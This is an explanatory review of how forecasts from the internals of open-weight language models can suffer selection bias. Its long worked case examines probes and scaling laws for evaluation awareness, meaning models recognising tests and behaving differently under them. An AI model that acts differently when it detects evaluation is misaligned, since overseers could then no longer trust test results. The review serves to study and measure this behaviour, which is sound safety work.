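# Selection Bias in Capability Forecasts Built on the Internals of Open-Weight Models

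## Forecasts from internal measurements and why they use open-weight models

Some forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are based on measurements of their inner workings. A researcher computes a number from the internals of each language model in a set, finds that it rises or falls with some ability, and uses that pattern to estimate the same ability in a model outside the set. Anyone can test a commercial chatbot by asking it questions, but only its developer can look inside, so outside researchers fit these patterns on open-weight models, whose inner workings are public. The most capable commercial models, which people most want forecasts about, are mostly not open-weight. This can lead to selection bias, an error that arises when the way cases entered a sample is related to the quantity under study. The size of this error in forecasts of this kind is still unsettled.

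### Weights, activations and degrees of openness

A language model is a neural network that reads text in small units (tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights hold what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters for the strength of connection between the network's nodes, which training adjusts repeatedly. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, from its weights and a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers treat this list, called a hidden vector, as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so they can analyze it geometrically.

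The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, so outsiders can run it and record every activation. They can reach a closed model only through a product or a paid interface, which generally gives them text and little else.

Developers can release or withhold code, weights and data separately, so the OECD describes openness as a spectrum. Ai2, an American research institute, reserves the term "fully open" for models released with their data and code as well as their weights. Its Olmo 3 models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, include the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through training), according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Few prominent models are this open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that the standard definition of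 open source requires. The weights are enough to take a measurement, but without the data and code, nobody outside the developer can tell which training choice produced the value.

One model name can also cover several sets of weights, and a metric can take a different value on each. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists pre-trained weights, intermediate checkpoint weights and fine-tuned weights as separate types.

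### Three internal metrics

An internal metric is a number that researchers compute from a model's weights or activations, and not from its answers.

The most common kind of internal measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from the model's activations. To build a probe for whether the model is being tested, the experimenter feeds it one set of prompts that resemble a safety test and another that resemble ordinary use, and records the hidden vectors at one layer. Subtracting the average vector for the ordinary prompts from the average for the test prompts gives a direction, and any new prompt is scored by how far its hidden vector lies along that direction. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate the two sets. It is the chance that a random test prompt scores above a random ordinary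 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the separation grows with model size along a power law. A high AUROC establishes that the information is present and that a linear rule can extract it, but only the model's behaviour can show whether the model uses it.

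The effective rank of a weight matrix needs no prompts at all. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values list those amounts. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

R(W) = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

which roughly counts the directions that do any work. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly 4. If one of the four holds 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each, the figure drops to about 1.2. Researchers often take the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the last one in the network, which turns the final hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier studies of Pythia, a family of small public models, had linked a low effective rank there to worse performance. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry,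 Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 models of their own to test that link and found that settings such as batch size also move the rank, without reliably moving performance. The same formula works on activations, if one stacks hidden vectors into a matrix first, and then goes by the name RankMe.

Representation dispersion captures how widely a model spreads its hidden vectors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, pass N pieces of text through a model, keep one vector E for each, normally from the final layer, and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

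D = 2/(N(N−1)) · Σ (over pairs i<j) [1 − (Eᵢ·Eⱼ)/(‖Eᵢ‖‖Eⱼ‖)]

The bracket is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Li and colleagues compare D with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. They sorted 100,000 segments of 512 tokens into bins by perplexity. In Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, the bins with lower perplexity had more widely spread vectors. Li and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra term that squeezed its vectors together. After 1,000 steps, its perplexity was 101.7, compared with 83.0 without the term. A term that pushed vectors apart lowered perplexity slightly.

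That is good evidence of a link across texts within one model, but a forecast needs a link across models, where the results are much less consistent. On QuAIL, a reading-comprehension benchmark, dispersion on correctly answered questions fell from 0.194 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.126 at 3 billion and 0.089 at 8 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it rose from 0.035 to 0.071 and 0.075 across the same model sizes.

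Li and colleagues also propose a variant, the dispersion gap, for choosing among versions of a model. For mathematics, it adds the average distance among digit tokens in the output matrix to the average distance between digits and everyday words. They report that the gap correctly ranks all the Qwen versions they tested by their scores on a mathematics benchmark, but the distances in their appendix support this only among versions of the same size. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model has a gap of 2.13 and scores 35.0 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter base model has a smaller gap, 1.43, but scores 49.8 per cent. Their practical advice is more cautious than their main claim, as they recommend the gap as a coarse filter within one family and one tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens).

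Metrics computed from activations also depend on the layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found on 32 text-embedding tasks that middle layers often carry richer features than the last one, whereas the correlation between dispersion and perplexity gets stronger with depth and barely exists in the early layers. An AUROC or dispersion value therefore applies to a particular layer and set of texts, not to the model as a whole.

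### The forecast in two steps

Researchers turn a metric into a forecast using a scale, a fitted relation that predicts capability or behaviour from the metric. They measure the metric m and the capability or behaviour y on each model in a pool, then fit a curve y = f(m). To forecast y for a target, a model outside the pool, they measure its m and read y off the curve. Suppose, as an invented example, that open models with a probe AUROC of 0.70 change their answers under test in 10 per cent of cases, and those with 0.80 do so in 20 per cent. A straight line through these points predicts 30 per cent for a target at 0.90.

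If the target model is closed, outsiders cannot measure m. They can instead predict it from something they know or can guess, mainly the model's size s. This requires a second curve, m = g(s), and the forecast becomes y = f(g(s)). Both curves are fitted to the pool, so any peculiarity of the pool can affect the forecast twice.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* follows this route part of the way. It fits AUROC against model size and concludes that the resulting law "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models". This supplies g but not f, because the experiment did not measure deceptive behaviour, and the link from a readable signal to the behaviour it might support is an assumption. Size is also a problematic input, as the paper acknowledges, because many frontier systems use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of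 the parameters are active for any given input.

Testing a model's answers is simpler than measuring its internals, and it also works on closed models. The main reason to measure internals anyway is the hope of early warning that a capability is about to appear. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* starts from the premise that loss, the usual measure of training progress, fails to explain how complex capabilities emerge. To find a better measure, Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models, of 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication, with frequent checkpoints. The hidden vectors first collapsed into a few dimensions and then spread out again, and accuracy on the hard tasks rose only after that. At checkpoints where a model could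 not yet give the right answer, a probe could already read it from the hidden vectors. RankMe changed before the capability appeared for every hard task at every model size. There was no such warning for easy tasks, because the models learned them during the collapse.

Billa found the same lead in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose geometry changed about 49,000 training steps before it could do a logical deduction task. That result comes from a single task with 26 questions and, like the rest of Billa's evidence, from following one model through its training. A scale compares finished models from different developers, and a signal that appears early in one training run may not mean the same thing at the same value in another.

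Internal measurements can also help when a model behaves differently under test, which makes its test results unreliable. A probe might detect the difference even when the answers don't show it. Some internal measurements also need little compute. The dispersion gap takes only some arithmetic on the output matrix, which an ordinary processor can do without running the model.

### The argument against such scales, and the reply

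The case against carrying a scale over from open-weight models to closed ones has four premises.

1. Outsiders can measure internal metrics only on open-weight models. This is close to true by definition. Developers can probe their own closed models, but they decide what to publish.

2. Open-weight models differ systematically from closed frontier models. The differences have to reach beyond capability to the training recipe, which is everything a developer chooses apart from size: data, optimiser settings, details of architecture and later fine-tuning. The recipe also includes any use of distillation, in which one model learns by imitating the outputs of another.

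3. These differences change the relation between metric and capability, and not only the range of values that the pool covers. If closed models merely score higher on a probe than any open model does, the forecaster is extending a line past its data, which is risky but familiar. If a closed model at an AUROC of 0.80 behaves unlike an open model at 0.80, the line is the wrong line, and more open models of the usual kind will not correct it.

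4. Nobody outside the developer can check the result on the target. An outsider can test a closed model's answers but has no measured m to set beside them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* admits that black-box access limits any attempt to validate its pattern on the most advanced models.

The concern about selection bias depends mostly on the claim that the relation between internal measurements and capabilities changes outside the pool of open-weight models. If the relation stayed the same, the pool would be a fairly harmless convenience sample. Forecasts are hardest to check where probes look most useful, because a model that acts differently under test gives poor evidence about whether a forecast of that behaviour came true.

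There are decent grounds for expecting open and closed models to have similar internals. They share a basic design, the transformer, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the architecture of most modern general-purpose models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) calls next-token training of such networks the common practice, citing reports on closed models from OpenAI and Google. The gap in capability is also short. Epoch AI, a research group, puts it at four months on average since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier,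 and notes that laboratories may have reached it sooner in private. With gaps this short, a forecaster may not have to extrapolate very far beyond the open-weight models. But these gaps are based on test scores, and two models can earn the same score with different internals.

Signs that networks develop similar internals provide more direct support. Joshi and colleagues examined 28 open-weight models and found that the number of dimensions the hidden vectors occupy typically grows through the early layers, peaks, and then shrinks as the model approaches its output. But the Llama and Pythia families followed distinct versions of this pattern, and the sample included no closed models. Billa found that RankMe followed nearly the same course over training in Pythia models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, with a correlation above 0.92 at almost every step. This is encouraging for extending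 a scale to larger models trained with the same recipe. Critics, however, have to show that recipes differ enough to change a forecast by an amount that matters, rather than just list the differences.

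## A worked case: the scaling law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* offered its scaling law as a forecast. Other researchers have since taken similar measurements on other open-weight models, which can show how much the forecast depends on the models used to make it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues give another account of the work behind the law in a forum post, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*.

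### From 203 questions to a power law

The method follows *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which applied it to a single model with 70 billion parameters. It starts with 203 yes-or-no questions about whether the model knows it is being evaluated. The experimenter runs the model on each question twice, once with the answer that acknowledges a test and once with the answer that denies it. At each layer, the difference between the average hidden vectors for the two answers again gives the probe's direction, which is scaled to length 1 and called v.

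Both versions contain the same question, so strictly speaking v separates "yes, this is a test" from "no, it isn't". The next step is to see whether it also separates examples of the two situations. The researchers take 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them typical of evaluation and half of deployment. A prompt x with T tokens gets the score

s(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ · v

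where hₜ is the hidden vector of token t at that layer. Each layer's scores give an AUROC, and the final metric is the greatest distance from 0.5 at any layer:

d = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Because d uses the distance from 0.5, a layer with an AUROC of 0.22 counts as much as one with 0.78, even though at 0.22 the ordinary prompts usually score as more test-like than the test prompts. A follow-up study, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), lists values for every layer of Phi-3-Medium. The highest is 0.73, but three layers have 0.22, so a reversed layer would set this model's d. A reversal is not necessarily a mistake, because the direction comes from the vector of a single answer token and the score averages over a whole prompt. But counting reversed layers means that d measures whether the prompts are separable along v,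 not whether the model represents the test prompts as tests.

Choosing the best layer also raises the result a little. The earlier 70B study used SAD to choose its layers and then ran further tests on the chosen probes, but the scaling study reports the SAD value itself. The highest of many noisy values tends to be too high, and large models have more layers to choose from, 80 in a 70B Llama compared with about 25 in a 1B Gemma. Sampling noise alone would probably favour the larger model by only about 0.01, too little to create a trend.

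The paper plots d against the number of parameters N and describes the result as a power law, d = aNᵇ. The text gives no values for a or b and no margin of error, and the figure has a smoothed trend line. Such a law cannot hold indefinitely, because d cannot exceed 0.5. As an invented example, suppose d were 0.15 at 1 billion parameters and 0.30 at 70 billion. Then b would be about 0.16, and the curve would reach perfect separation (d = 0.5) at about 1.6 trillion parameters.

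### Ten models and a missing family

The abstract reports a sample of 15 models from four families, but the paper names only ten models outside Qwen: five sizes of Gemma 3 (0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), and GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen models may account for the other five, but that would make five families, and the main analysis leaves Qwen out. Gemma 3 is the only family with more than two sizes. Llama 3.1 70B is the only model with more than 27 billion parameters, so the upper end of the curve, where any forecast has to start, depends heavily on it. Models from the same developer are also not independent observations, so these ten carry less information than ten independent models would.

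Chaudhary and colleagues also measured Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but removed it because the smaller Qwen models showed unusually strong awareness, in a pattern inconsistent with the other families. They linked this to reports that Qwen's training data had included benchmark questions. In their appendix, they report that awareness in Qwen does not rise with size. The forum post still has an abstract, written in the future tense, that names Qwen and Llama as the families to study, so Qwen seems to have been central to the original plan.

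The researchers say they left out Qwen partly because its results disagreed with those of the other families. Excluding a family for that reason makes the remaining families agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the law holds across families. Leaving out a contaminated family is legitimate if the evidence of contamination is independent of that disagreement, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing the Qwen results. But they applied the rule unevenly by keeping Gemma 3 27B, which departed from its own family's pattern and had its best layer at layer 3, much like Qwen 2.5 32B at layer 2.

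The researchers report that four of the five families they measured followed the trend and one did not, although GPT-OSS, one of the four, had only one model and could hardly have departed from it. The exclusion hides this split, which is the most useful fact in the study for a forecaster. Anyone forecasting a sixth family should allow a fair chance that it won't follow the trend either, but the main figure shows only the four families that did.

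### Measuring again with Qwen included

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same probing method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. It also asked each model directly whether each SAD prompt came from an evaluation or deployment. The table gives the highest probe AUROC at any layer, the position of that layer (0 is the start of the network and 1 the end), and the share of correct answers to the direct question.

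| Model | Peak probe AUROC | Position of peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
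| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, AUROC rises, drops and partly recovers in Qwen, but falls steadily in Gemma 2. The smallest Llama has the highest AUROC of any model. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the differences among the three largest Qwen models could be noise. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise, and the drop in Qwen between 3B and 7B probably is too.

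If a forecaster can measure only one model from each family and fits a straight line of AUROC against the logarithm of size, the choice of sizes alone can reverse the forecast, even when every family is included and every measurement is sound. With Llama 3B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 14B, the line rises by about 0.06 for each tenfold increase in size and predicts an AUROC of 0.83 at a trillion parameters. With Llama 1B, Qwen 7B and Gemma 27B, it falls by about 0.20 per tenfold increase and predicts 0.26. Of the 36 ways to choose one model per family, 5 give a rising line and 31 a falling one. A line through all 11 models falls by about 0.07 per tenfold increase.

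Manek argues that the original study missed these patterns because it included too few models from each family. This criticism applies to Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS but not to Gemma 3, for which the study had five sizes. Manek also tested none of the original ten models, only other generations of Gemma and Llama. The results therefore don't show whether the law describes the models it was fitted on, but they are evidence against extending it to other models, as a forecast must.

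Manek tested in two ways whether Qwen had memorised the SAD benchmark. The first test gave each model the first 60 per cent of a SAD question and compared its continuation with the real ending. The overlap was low for all 11 models, from 0.114 to 0.158 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen did not stand out. The second compared how well each model predicted the SAD questions and a set of similar questions. Memorised text should be easier to predict, but the SAD questions were harder to predict for every model, by factors of 1.2 to 6.3. This test is fairly weak, because the SAD questions may simply be harder text and the comparison set overlaps with them. Neither test rules out a looser kind of contamination, in which a model's training data included a lot of text about AI evaluations in general. Still, the earlier evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks,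 and Manek found no sign that it had memorised SAD.

The last column is relevant to the forecast's other step, from metric to behaviour. Peak AUROC and accuracy are essentially uncorrelated across the 11 models, with a coefficient of about −0.09. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe result and answers at chance, although only 60 per cent of its answers were usable. Even with a new model's AUROC, a forecaster could infer almost nothing from this pool about how well that model could identify a test when asked.

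### Size against training

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models from seven families. Each model read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether they came from an evaluation. The main detection score is the AUROC of those judgements, so it measures behaviour rather than the output of a probe. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. The largest of these gains, in Gemma 2 9B, was greater than the gain associated with a hundredfold increase in size.

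They also ran mean-difference probes on 36 model variants of up to 14 billion parameters, the closest thing to a large repeat of the original measurement. A line fitted to the 36 AUROC values changes by less than 0.01 per tenfold increase in model size. The original study's use of only instruction-tuned models does not explain the difference, because a line through the eleven instruction-tuned models whose base version is also in the sample rises by only about 0.01. Instruction tuning consistently improved the models' own judgements, but it raised the probe's AUROC in four of these eleven pairs and lowered it in seven, with changes from −0.08 to +0.12.

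The original finding holds up well in one model family, Gemma 3. For the instruction-tuned models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Nayan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.680, 0.755 and 0.810, and Singh and Chaudhary found 0.61, 0.75 and 0.79. Five of the ten models the law is based on are Gemma 3 models. The base versions of the same three models show no such rise (0.761, 0.773 and 0.696), so the law may partly describe the effect of Google's instruction tuning on Gemma 3.

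The two larger studies also give some idea of how repeatable these measurements are. Their values for the two Llama 3.2 models agree to within about 0.01, but their Gemma 2 results move in opposite directions between 2B and 9B. Manek reports a fall from 0.756 to 0.660, whereas Nayan and colleagues report a rise, from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base versions and from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned ones. The decline in Gemma 2 is therefore less certain than Manek's table alone suggests, and the same caution applies to any scaling trend whose slope depends on differences of this size.

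Following one model through its training separates the effect of training from that of size more cleanly. This is possible with Olmo 3 because Ai2 released its intermediate stages. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed the 7B and 32B versions at four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and the final reasoning model. They built the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts that presented a task as coming from a real user or from an evaluator. The probe could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones in the base models. Its AUROC rose significantly with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed with supervised fine-tuning, and its cosine similarity with the base model's direction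 was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The directions at the three later stages were almost identical to one another, with cosine similarities of 0.998 or more.

The model's written reasoning showed a different pattern. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) counted how often it mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference optimisation and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average across five safety benchmarks. They traced much of this to the training data. On the same safety prompts, 21 per cent of the fine-tuning answers, which came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, mentioned a possible test, compared with 8 per cent of the preferred answers used in preference optimisation.

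Model size was constant throughout, so parameter count cannot explain these changes. They are evidence that a training recipe can change both an internal metric and a behaviour, and that the two need not change together. But Olmo 3 is only one recipe, and Bharadwaj and Kirk doubt that their analysis would apply to frontier models, which are trained quite differently.

### What the probe detects

A probe can separate tests from ordinary use by format alone, because test questions also look different. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, then rewrote ordinary user requests in the format of a benchmark. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test prompts written in a conversational style. When Devbunova varied format and purpose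 independently in the training data, the probe misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the conversational test prompts. The model's activations did contain usable information about purpose, but the usual training data had led the probe to rely on format.

This result does not transfer directly to the scaling law, because it covers one model and its probe was trained on a contrast between benchmark questions and chat, whereas the 203 questions behind the law all share one format. Format could still affect the choice of layer. If the two halves of SAD differ in layout, choosing the layer that best separates them favours layers where v happens to align with layout. Nayan and colleagues tried the same kind of mean-difference probe on Devbunova's format-controlled prompts in ten Gemma variants, and the best layers reached AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75, which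 suggests that format is not the whole signal, at least in Gemma.

It would be worse for a forecast if the cue models respond to changed with their size. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models, none of them Qwen, to explain why a prompt looked like a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, about 90 per cent or more of the explanations pointed to formatting or artificial-looking details. In Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3-Medium the share was 60 to 66 per cent, and most of the other explanations cited a known benchmark or the prompt's purpose. A model's explanation may not match its internal processing. If it does, the curve mostly measures sensitivity to layout in smaller models and something closer to awareness in larger ones, so a single power law fitted to both has no clear meaning.

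### A power law that includes Qwen

None of this means that probe results are too erratic to forecast. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones. They tracked the error E = 1 − AUROC, which can keep shrinking towards zero, so a power law does not run into a ceiling as it does with distance from 0.5. For Qwen 2.5 on the truth task, they found

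E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

with N in billions of parameters. The error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and no model was more than 0.012 from the curve. This is the family that the evaluation-awareness study had removed for not following a trend.

Part of the difference may come from the number of examples. Wu and Wei found that with D labels the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

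where B is 3,400 for Qwen 2.5. The second term is the part of the gap between guessing and the model's best possible result that the probe has not yet closed. With a million labels it almost vanishes. With about 400 examples, roughly what the 203 questions supply, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.53 for a 0.5B model and 0.72 for a 72B model, far below the 0.82 and 0.94 that a million labels would give. Wu and Wei used a more complex probe on a different task, so these figures are only a guide. They do suggest that a probe built from a few hundred examples says more about how easily a probe can learn the property from a model than about how much information the model holds.

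The law held in every family, but with a different slope in each. Doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen 2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. (OLMo-3 had only two sizes, and a line fits any two points.) Wu and Wei also fitted the law to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger one, coming within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which probes for capitulation (roughly, a model's tendency to give way when a user pushes back), found that even the shape of the trend differed between families. In Llama the probe's AUROC rose gradually, from 0.569 to 0.655 to 0.710. In Qwen it stayed flat up to 3B and then jumped, a step the paper calls "a fact about Qwen rather than about scale in general".

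The safest forecasts are for a larger model in a family that the forecaster has already measured, which is rarely possible with a closed model. Suppose that a probe has an error of 0.10 on an open model, and that a closed model is ten times larger. The predicted error is 0.04 with the Qwen3.5 slope and 0.08 with the Ministral-3 slope. The forecaster cannot tell from the open data which slope to use, or whether the closed model would start from the same error. None of these studies measured the activations of a closed frontier model, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests closed models through their public interfaces. The spread among open families is therefore the best available guide to how wrong such a forecast could be. However, open-weight measurements alone cannot show whether closed models differ from open ones by more or less than Qwen 2.5 differs from Gemma 3.

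## How the open-weight pool differs from closed frontier models

Outsiders can compare open and closed models on test scores, estimates of training compute, release dates and documentation, but not on activations. They can also look at how a model gets into a pool. Its developer has to release the weights, and a researcher then has to choose it, usually from those that fit the available hardware and software. Both steps tend to remove the largest and most capable models.

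### What developers release

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 13 times as many. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Alibaba similarly lets anyone download Qwen3-235B but offers Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, only through an interface. Outside researchers can therefore study the internals of only those Qwen models whose weights Alibaba chose to release.

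The decision to release a model's weights can also depend on the ability being forecast. Developers cannot withdraw weights once they are public, and users can strip out the safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* That gives developers a reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its new model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA reported that Z.ai would delay the public release by about two weeks for more security checks. By October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on cyber tasks, so researchers lost little from the delay. If developers kept such models closed permanently, the open-weight pool would lack models that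 are strong in the ability being forecast.

Release policies also change with business strategy. Meta, whose Llama models appear in many pools, argued publicly for open models in 2024 but offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through an interface. Baidu switched from closed to open releases, citing the success of DeepSeek's open release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A pool assembled in one year may therefore represent different developers from one assembled two years later.

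### What researchers can run

At the usual two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one graphics processor (GPU), while a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* that its open-weight model of that name has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the same precision, it would need 5.6 terabytes, or nine servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each.

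The models in published pools are far smaller than that. Only one model used to derive the evaluation-awareness law has more than 27 billion parameters, and Nayan and colleagues ran their probes on models of up to 14 billion. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* used OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models of up to 12 billion. Even the Qwen 2.5 series that Wu and Wei measured ends at 72 billion. Kimi K3 has 39 times as many total parameters as the largest model in that series, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion for each token, or 1.4 times as many. How far a forecaster has to extrapolate depends heavily on whether the total or the per-token count matters for the metric, which is unclear.

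Hardware seems to limit the pool's capability more than release decisions do. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, Mozilla put the best open model 3 points behind the closed leader in September 2026. The best model that runs on one server was 10 points behind the closed leader, and the best that runs on a single GPU was 23 points behind.

Age adds to the difference. Manek's 2026 study used Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, all released in 2024. Gemma 2 9B scores 119.5 on the ECI, nearly 39 points below GPT-5.5. Such models are useful to researchers because they take little compute to run and are familiar from earlier work, but the well-known estimates of a short gap describe the best open models, not these older ones.

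### How far behind the best open models are

The lag between open and closed models is how many months back one has to go to find a closed model as good as the best open one. Epoch AI calculated it for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

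This standard is generous, because an open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required its score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The choice of rule matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. Its score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, is above that of GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below that of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

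Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and looked for the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends almost as much on the measurement date as on the method.

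Other estimates measure the gap separately for different kinds of test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, 8 of them with questions that are not public. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. AISI looks for closed models that perform about as well as a given open model, first on 70 short cyber tasks and then on multi-step simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's result for another leading open model.

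| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
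| CAISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Digital Watch | CAISI's overall measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lags in the table vary between tests, which suggests that open models have a different profile of strengths from closed models. If they simply matched closed models from a few months earlier, every test would show about the same lag, regardless of difficulty. Some of the variation must be noise, because each figure depends on a few models with irregular release dates. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, whereas Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cyber ability than in general ability. Timing may explain this difference, since AISI observed unusually large jumps in cyber ability in two closed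 models from April 2026, and the open models in its comparison had caught up only with earlier closed models.

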